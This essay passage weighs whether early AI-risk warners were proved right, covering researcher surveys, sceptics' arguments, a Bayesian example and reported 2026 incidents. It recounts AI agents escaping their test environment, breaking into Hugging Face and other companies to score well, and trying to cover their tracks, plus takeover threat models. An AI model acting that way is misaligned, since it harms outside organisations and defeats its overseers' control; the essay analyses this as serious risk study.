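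The technology writer Ramez Naam collected sceptical researchers' views in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Etzioni objected that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". This is a serious objection, because a program can be brilliant at chess without being able to do anything else, and Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it can act on its own off switch. But the objection is reassuring only if companies keep their most intelligent systems from acting independently.

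Michael Littman of Brown University, another of Naam's sceptics, called "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Polhemus (2015) repeated his words on the department's blog in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*. The warners had already disowned that prediction. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two people worried about AI, said that a machine could wipe people out as a side effect of something else, without waking up and wanting them dead.

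Those two authors also expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, so they could accept much of what Ng said about timing. But they disagreed with him about whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades, as with climate change.

Some sceptics went further and doubted that superintelligence was possible. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* criticises a report from the Stanford study that grew out of the AAAI panel for this view. It also answers the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than a human" has no clear meaning. The article replies that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless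 too, even though chimpanzees survive because people allow it.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni's article against Bostrom relied on a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, or 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

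Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from his survey that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked respondents about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" but was very worried. They pointed out that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

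Their criticism is right, because a person can expect a disaster in 40 years and want to start preparing now. Still, hardly any of the fellows surveyed expected superintelligence soon, and a quarter rejected the idea outright.

### Agreement

Alexander answered Naam in May 2015 with a list of his own. He included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligent AI. He found ten living researchers who qualified, and added Turing and I. J. Good. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) soon recommended the list on the Future of Life Institute's site.

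The eminent researchers on the list took superintelligence seriously, but not all of them warned against it. Hans Moravec looked forward to the machines as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), thought that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. He wanted social and legal arrangements to make the change go well, and thought ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable.

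Alexander picked his names to counter Naam's, so neither list shows what a typical researcher thought. His most interesting evidence is Russell's remark that senior colleagues who had never publicly expressed concern were privately coming to think the issue very serious. Russell was an advocate reporting private conversations, so readers can't check his claim, but it would explain why support seemed to appear so quickly around 2015.

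Alexander saw little real controversy. He wrote that the sceptics kept saying human-level AI was nowhere near and anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. MIRI now wants a halt itself, so at least some of the people sceptics argued with in 2015 held a milder position then than they do now.

### What surveys found

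Surveys are better evidence than lists because the people running them choose whom to ask before they know the answers. The first three surveys in the table are too old to show much about what researchers think now.

| Survey | Who replied | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 of 549 people (31%), including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers | How good or bad would human-level machine intelligence be for humanity? | Over half of the most-cited group gave at least 15% to "on balance bad" or worse |
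| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences (21%) | How likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction? | Median 5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows (41%) | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 67.5%: in more than 25 years; 25%: never |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues (about 15%) | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
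| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (10%) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the first of these surveys, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and posted it as a preprint in 2025. Dafoe and Russell cited its result for the most-cited researchers in arguing against Etzioni. That result is weaker than they made it sound, for two reasons. Only 29 of those researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15, and an outcome can be bad on balance without anyone dying.

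Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led the other series since 2016. In her first survey, six years before ChatGPT, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) noted that, strangely, the same researchers were divided over whether this made it an important problem to work on. A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be enormous in any other industry. Either many respondents had not thought through their answers, or they saw nothing they could do about the risk.

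The survey had grown a good deal by 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked about extinction in several ways. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered a version about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

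The newest survey results appeared in September 2026, although the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power had doubled to 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same average and median as Portfolio.

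Nine in ten of those invited did not answer, however, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how much this could affect the 2023 results, in which about 40 per cent gave extinction or something similarly bad a 10 per cent chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, they would make up 40 per cent of the replies even if they were only 18 per cent of researchers. The same assumption would reduce the latest 51 per cent to about 26.

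That would still be a quarter of the field, and nobody knows whether the bias is that large. It could run the other way for some groups. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. But self-selection can have a big effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

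The wording of the questions also matters a lot. In the latest survey, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give even odds to the automation of every occupation until 2098. Slate Star Codex noticed a similar puzzle in the 2016 answers. Researchers expected AI research to be the last listed job to be automated, in about 80 years, yet expected the automation of all jobs to take 125 years. People who answer like this probably don't have a worked-out forecast, so their figures for extinction deserve caution as well.

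The respondents' priorities also differ from those of the early warners. In the latest survey, about 83 per cent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace and 34 per cent a slower one, but 72 per cent wanted more safety research.

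*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In 2009, the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about the same process.

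### Why specialists were wary

AI researchers had heard confident forecasts of human-level machines before, many of them from their own teachers. In a study of past AI forecasts written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

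By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard it would be to build human-level AI. After about 1973 few of them discussed it as something that might arrive in the medium term, and older researchers warned younger ones that overclaiming could damage the field's reputation. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers who had lived through this had good reason to avoid strangers who talked about superintelligence, whether those strangers expected it to bring paradise or extinction.

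Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early hype about AI. A much-quoted 1970 *Life* magazine article quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter made other careless errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

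The failed forecasts were a sound reason to distrust anyone who said human-level AI was close, but they had no bearing on whether such a machine would be safe, which was Bostrom's main subject. He did not claim in *Superintelligence* that a breakthrough was near, and he thought the respondents to his own survey had put too little probability on late arrival dates.

### Whether it was reasonable to dismiss them

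Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, has examined his own response to the warnings more carefully than most. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that he knew of nothing that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might be thousands of years away. He described his uncertainty as "in the exponent", meaning that he could not say whether it would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years.

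In *On being wrong about AI*, written in late 2023, Aaronson argues that he had little basis in 2009 for predicting what was coming. Yudkowsky did not expect it either. He seems to have thought that someone would have to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but the progress came from making neural networks bigger. Even now, nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which size. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented that specialists in 2010 thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress was impossible.

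Aaronson criticizes himself for having demanded evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from people who expected things to stay much the same. Someone who has no idea when a technology will arrive should give some weight to its arriving soon. He now thinks people should never use radical ignorance as an excuse for assuming in practice that nothing much will happen.

Ng's remark has the same weakness. He said he didn't know when dangerous AI would come, yet he reasoned as if it were centuries off. Most of his colleagues expected it much sooner. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, within the lifetime of many people who heard the joke. Ng's doubt that anyone knew how to do useful work on the problem was better founded, and MIRI later judged that its own engineering programme of those years had largely failed.

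In 2010 or 2015, researchers could reasonably doubt that superintelligence was near and work on something else. But members of the AAAI panel wanted to assure the public that the danger was remote, which was less reasonable because they had no method for showing that it was.

### Which reactions people remember

Aaronson wrote his essay because some rationalists were ridiculing him on Twitter for what he had said 14 years earlier. They also disliked his estimate of about a 2 per cent chance of a paperclip-style AI takeover. He joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the roughly 50 per cent his rationalist friends considered sane and the roughly 0.1 per cent his other friends did, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. Other people had earlier confidently ridiculed him for deciding that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a real advance.

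Early warners were mocked, but they were not the only targets, and the surviving examples are a poor guide to how common the mockery was. People are more likely to repeat a good insult than a conversation in which a stranger said "that's cool" and changed the subject, and the senior researchers who agreed with Russell in private left nothing to quote. Those who stayed in the field also had a reason to keep repeating the insults once events seemed to be proving them right, whereas anyone who was persuaded by a colleague's objection in 2010 and left has no such story to tell.

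A fair sample would require asking researchers at the time. Müller and Bostrom tried this with the 100 most-cited people in AI, but 71 did not reply. They may have been busy or thought the questions ridiculous.

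## What deep learning, ChatGPT and the events of 2026 confirmed

People who think events have vindicated the early warners usually point to deep learning, to ChatGPT, or to the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026. These are evidence for different things. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people around them made at least four predictions that a reader can check separately:

1. Very capable AI is possible and may come soon.
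2. It will matter enormously.
3. AI systems will act against their makers' intentions.
4. Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, meaning unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

A person can believe the first three and reject the fourth, and plenty of AI researchers do.

### Very capable AI

A neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which showed that the method could label photographs, a long way from general intelligence. In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a new design for neural networks. Singal credits the paper with starting the field's "astonishingly rapid adolescence". ChatGPT used this design, and in late 2022 it could talk about almost anything, though it still got simple sums wrong.

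The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score has no natural unit, but Scott Alexander thinks it closely matches people's impressions of how capable each model is.

Mowshowitz reported in his Thanksgiving 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that dates from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and a newsletter is not an authoritative source for that confirmation.

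Marvin Minsky's example of a dangerous machine was one that used up the Earth's resources to prove this theorem. If Claude's proof is sound, Claude proved it without doing that. This is slightly reassuring, although Minsky's machine would need those resources only if it couldn't find an easier way.

Nobody has built a superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) said current systems were not there yet but were on track to become smarter than humans within a few years. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they might not.

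Today's systems are also less dependable than their best results suggest. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) compares them to Ferraris and thinks most people would usually be better off with a Corolla.

The claim that very capable AI is possible has held up extremely well. The claim that it would arrive soon is harder to judge, because that depends on whose date one uses, and some of the early dates were badly wrong.

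### Whether it matters enormously

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. Singal reports that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code themselves. In Pew polls that The Nation cites, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026.

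"Enormously" could mean that AI becomes one of the world's biggest industries and a major political issue, which has more or less happened. It could also mean that AI changes human life as much as farming or the steam engine did. This has not happened yet; the explosive economic growth that Matthews still doubts, for example, has not appeared.

The companies' huge valuations are awkward evidence because they measure what investors expect rather than what AI has done, and because the warnings may have helped create them. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, argues that people who proclaimed that AI would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. If he is right, the warnings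 helped cause some of what they seem to have predicted.

### Systems that act against their makers' intentions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them, coordinated in ways the company had not anticipated, and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were involved. Singal points out that OpenAI did not notice anything until Hugging Face told it.

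The Nation reports that by mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other companies, and Meta had disclosed one. Security researchers blamed OpenAI's agents for attacks on more than two dozen further sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The company did confirm that its agents had reached RubyGems, a widely used library of code, but called their activity there "benign". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, OpenAI then had to withdraw its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures.

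The agents apparently had an ordinary aim, which was to do well on their test. In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk described the break-in to Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford. Mounk said the agents searched the internet for solutions to the test problems and for anything else that would help them. This is very close to what Wiener and Omohundro had described. The agents sought more access because it was useful for the task, and this required no hostility toward anyone.

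ChatGPT had been a less clear-cut case. A chatbot asked to plan a paperclip factory can explain why nobody wants the Earth turned into paperclips. Some people took this as a sign that machines would understand what their makers meant and therefore do it. But Bostrom had already written in *Superintelligence* that a machine might understand its makers' intentions and still pursue its own goal. The events of July fit his account better, since agents made from language models presumably had some idea that OpenAI did not want them to attack another company.

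The incidents did not include everything the warners had predicted. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence, as The Nation acknowledges, and they did not prevent OpenAI from shutting them down. The incidents are also weaker evidence about systems in ordinary use because of the lowered safeguards Hart described.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody knows what the full distance is, so the percentage mostly conveys her alarm. Her better reason for alarm was that future swarms could cover their tracks more successfully and companies could play down what they found, so the first warning might be the clearest.

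In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a long-time reader of LessWrong describes being frightened by Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022, drifting towards a more moderate view, and finding *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* underwhelming. The agents' misbehaviour changed how the writer felt. A real event naturally has more effect than a book, but someone who already expected agents to misbehave in this way had little reason to change their estimate of the danger when it happened, even if the danger felt more vivid.

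The third prediction has come true in general terms, but it was the least distinctive of the four, as Citron's work on benefits systems shows. The warners deserve more credit for the specific idea that a capable machine would seek access and resources to pursue a harmless goal.

### Superintelligence kills everyone by default

In his September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares repeats the book's conditional claim but calls everyone's death only "the most likely outcome". The prediction is untested because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. People still being alive doesn't count against it, since Soares never said that GPT-6 would kill them.

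Even the sympathetic Mowshowitz was thankful at Thanksgiving that people were not dead and did not "yet seem doomed".

Soares also told the chief executive of *The Atlantic* that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in less than a decade at over 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. This dated forecast could fail while the conditional one remained untested. If governments agreed to stop AI development in 2027, for example, people would probably still be here in 2036, and Soares could fairly say that his advice had worked.

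Soares has not paid into his retirement account since around 2016, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). This shows that he means what he says, but not that he is right. He has also lived through the decade since he stopped saving.

The AI takeover story that fills the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shouldn't count for or against the book, whether events took another course or some detail later turned up in the news. Alexander notes in *Book Review* that the book offers the story as one example of how things might go.

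Soares claims that AI researchers now widely accept a weaker version of his view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. The latest AI Impacts survey gives him some support, though its response rate was low. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Predictions like these deserve more attention if many experts come to share them, but that agreement doesn't show that they have come true.

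Some critics accept nearly all of the argument for extinction except the last step, that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how a superintelligence might come to have the wrong goals, but only two or three vague paragraphs to how it kills everyone. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, always assumed that superintelligence was possible. He doubts that it could move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation quickly, or prepare a coordinated global attack without anyone noticing. A chess player can be sure of losing to a much better opponent without knowing which moves will do it, but Kaveh thinks the physical world has too much friction for the same reasoning to work there.

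Kaveh's argument is a good objection to a sudden takeover. It is weaker against a slow one, because people already mine the materials and build the data centres, and they would presumably keep doing so for a machine that seemed useful, so the machine could wait. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the early dates than to doubt that extinction could ever happen.

Skorburg thinks the unreliability of current agents protects people from a takeover, but only for now. He worries more about what happens when companies try to make up for that unreliability, because he expects them to rebuild human work around whatever the machines can do.

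### A worked example

Progress in AI does not settle the argument about extinction, as one enthusiast shows. Prakash Narayanan, who comments on AI news, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and that it may already be smarter than any individual human. In Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he nevertheless puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many competing AIs will keep any one of them from running away with the future. (He also sees a 5 per cent chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by then. Like Moravec, he doesn't seem to count this as a catastrophe.)

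A small calculation shows how two people can watch the same progress and still disagree about what it means. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose someone considers three possibilities before deep learning takes off, and gives each a prior, meaning a probability before seeing the evidence:

- AI becomes powerful soon and is lethal: 10 per cent.
- AI becomes powerful soon and people can control it: 20 per cent.
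- No powerful AI arrives soon: 70 per cent.

Then AI improves very rapidly. To apply Bayes' theorem, the person estimates how likely this progress would have been under each of the three possibilities, multiplies each likelihood by that possibility's prior, and divides each product by their sum, which is 0.31.

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood of rapid progress | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
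|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and lethal | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 25.8% |
| Powerful and controllable | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 51.6% |
| No powerful AI soon | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 22.6% |

The probability of lethal AI has risen from 10 to about 26 per cent, so this person has good reason to be much more worried. But controllable AI is still twice as likely as lethal AI, as it was at the start, because rapid progress is equally probable whether powerful AI is lethal or controllable. Rapid progress is evidence only against the view that powerful AI was a long way off.

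Now suppose that AI systems start to misbehave, and that the probability of this is 0.9 if AI is lethal and 0.5 if people can control it. The odds of lethal to controllable AI rise from 1:2 to 9:10, so the two possibilities are now almost equally likely. Progress could not change these odds, but misbehaviour does. Someone who started with odds of 1:29 would only reach about 1:16, so people with different priors can both reason correctly and still disagree widely.

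The dispute is over the two likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.5, which nobody knows. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who was worrying about AI doom as early as 2016, has since changed his mind. He told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that he expects security failures to give people many chances to learn, fight back and stop development if they need to. If he is right, a controllable technology would produce clumsy, visible failures as it became safer. Someone who gave such failures a likelihood of 0.9 in both cases would leave the ratio at 1 to 2. Someone who thought a lethal system would hide its intentions until it was ready might reverse the two likelihoods, which would move the ratio to 5 to 18 and make the July incidents mildly good news.

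I would not push that last view very far.

 The agents tried to cover up what they had done, according to The Nation, and OpenAI missed it anyway.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can be controlled. In October, Mowshowitz described in *AI #191* a new claim that most neurons in a neural network have a single meaning, which researchers could label one by one. He thought the first reactions were overblown, but still lowered his estimate of how hard alignment will be. In the same issue he noted "quite a few misalignment incidents", which gave him a reason to raise that estimate.

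### The authors' review after a year

On 16 September 2026, a year after their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares published a review on LessWrong with their colleague Duncan Sabien, titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; "So8res" is Soares's username). They offered to give away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

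They began their account of the year with the AI agents of 2025, which could do software tasks that take a person hours. By March 2026, they wrote, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a nation state's in its model Mythos, and in April it announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. They dated the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, two months before the agents began hacking other companies. They wrote that OpenAI was only partly open about this at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things had been much worse. They also used the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations" that started, died out and started again over the summer.

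These events are good evidence for the first and third predictions. The words "stumbled upon" matter because the book argues that companies grow their systems without knowing what abilities or aims they will have. A less dramatic word than "civilizations" would fit the evidence better.

The book's own record is harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the book's thesis, that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, as the one easy prediction in a subject where the details are hard to foresee. The book makes few predictions for the twelve months after its publication, so few could have failed in that time. Its authors are also judging their own work, though they did so publicly.

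### Critics who said the forecasts had failed

Earlier in 2026, the technology policy writer Casey Mock had concluded the opposite. In a passage that Marcus quotes with approval, Mock called the doomers' forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong", because the course of events they imagined kept failing to happen.

Mock is right that some of the early warners' forecasts with specific dates failed. But his verdict on all four predictions was already doubtful when he made it, and the break-in at Hugging Face has made it much harder to defend. Very capable AI has arrived, and some of it has escaped its makers' control. The prediction about superintelligence has not come true, but it has not yet been tested.

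Mock's criticism of the doomers' politics has held up better. He argues that they treated politicians as game pieces that would respond sensibly to a careful argument, and forgot about bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. They warned for years about uncontrollable machines, but apparently did not consider what the people running the US government would do after hearing that the technology would decide the course of history. Marcus cites a dispute between Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. When Dario Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

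Marcus also published a list of what language models could not do, which he had drafted in the summer of 2025. He thought it beggared belief that engineers would solve all these problems within 24 to 36 months. That period won't end until 2027 or 2028, but some of the items already look dated:

- He was hard-pressed to find any domain where language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents did so for weeks, although this was hardly the sort of autonomy anyone wanted.
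- He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is sound, they now can in at least part of mathematics.
- He wrote that approximating human behaviour is easy but getting things to work reliably is hard, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Skorburg reports that Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo took more than a decade to get there, however, and Skorburg agrees with Marcus that today's AI agents are unreliable.

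So Marcus underestimated what the models would soon do, but he was probably right that their performance would be uneven. After Coxon resigned, Marcus wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do any time soon, but that the account of how the two companies think was disconcerting and plausible (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*). He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has 10 or 20 years.

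David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a similar claim to Mock's in August 2025. He argued that the doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, but that the leading companies were staying close together and overtaking one another. So far he is right about this. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, as Mowshowitz reported, and Google had new models too.

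Sacks refuted one story about how superintelligence might arrive, but he didn't refute the wider fear of it. Close competition doesn't make each company's systems obedient, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents that broke into other organisations. Soares and Yudkowsky think competition is part of the danger, because a company that fears its rivals has less time to make sure its systems are safe.

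### The sceptics' own forecasts

Anyone who scores the warners' predictions should also score those of the people who disagreed with them. Several of those critics debated language models by email in 2022. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were mostly more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Those abilities turned out to predict later progress better than the blunders did.

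Steven Pinker of Harvard has argued against the warners for years. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another". This is a reasonable complaint about predictions of extinction, because a conclusion that depends on many doubtful steps can easily be improbable. But it did not help him foresee how capable AI would become.

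In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and answered with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, Pinker thinks that scenarios such as the paperclip machine rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without enough constraints seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Like Marcus, he notes the irony that many of the people driving the race came from the group that had warned about it.

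Alexander, who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, replied with a letter. Pinker's first argument, which was close to Kevin Kelly's, was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from people to superintelligence. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he only needs this trend to continue. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that used Pinker's style of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A cruise ship is larger than a person, even though people and snakes are large in different ways.

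Alexander then reads Pinker's record as showing that he doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the argument was partly about whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Each time, the next models did better. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will stop just short of human ability.

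Alexander clearly wins this part of the exchange, and Pinker has conceded some of it, but it concerns capability. Pinker also wrote that any intelligent system is limited by its need for knowledge it can get only from observation and experiment. Better test scores don't refute this claim, which resembles Kaveh's point about the physical world. The July incidents do count against Pinker's argument about the drive to dominate. OpenAI's agents broke into another company because doing so seemed useful for a test, and they needed no wish to dominate it.

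Other sceptics dismissed the warnings as marketing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in 2023 that talk of AI taking over the world makes the software sound magically powerful. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". They may be right about some executives' motives, since frightening claims have not deterred investors, but a warning that serves as marketing can still be true. The marketing theory also fits Coxon poorly, because he attacked the company he was leaving, and it fits the Hugging Face case even worse, because outsiders uncovered much of what happened.

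Kaplan avoids these mistakes. He thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but he still compares the risk of extinction to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. No test result or break-in so far proves him wrong or Soares right.

People who did not scoff at the warners also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a good forecasting record, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert it surveys is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect capable systems earlier than most experts do, but it doesn't make those systems more or less likely to be lethal, because the experts' error was about speed.

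## The early warners' failed predictions

Before Yudkowsky warned people about superintelligence, he warned them about nanotechnology and wanted to build a superintelligence to protect them from it. People who tell the lone-warner story usually start a few years later, after he had changed his mind about building superintelligence, so they leave out some forecasts that went badly wrong.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

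Yudkowsky expected engineers to build machines that could assemble almost anything, including weapons, atom by atom. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he last revised when he was about twenty, he guessed this would happen "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet.

Yudkowsky (1999) estimated in *The Plan to Singularity* that, if progress continued at its current rate, nanotechnology had a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and an even chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened.

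Nobody had built such a machine by 2020, and nobody has since. His 95 per cent range left a 5 per cent chance of a date outside it. If he split that evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave the actual outcome a chance of about 1 in 40. He had some basis for his dates, though, because he started from a forecast of 2015 by Eric Drexler, the best-known authority on the subject, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995.

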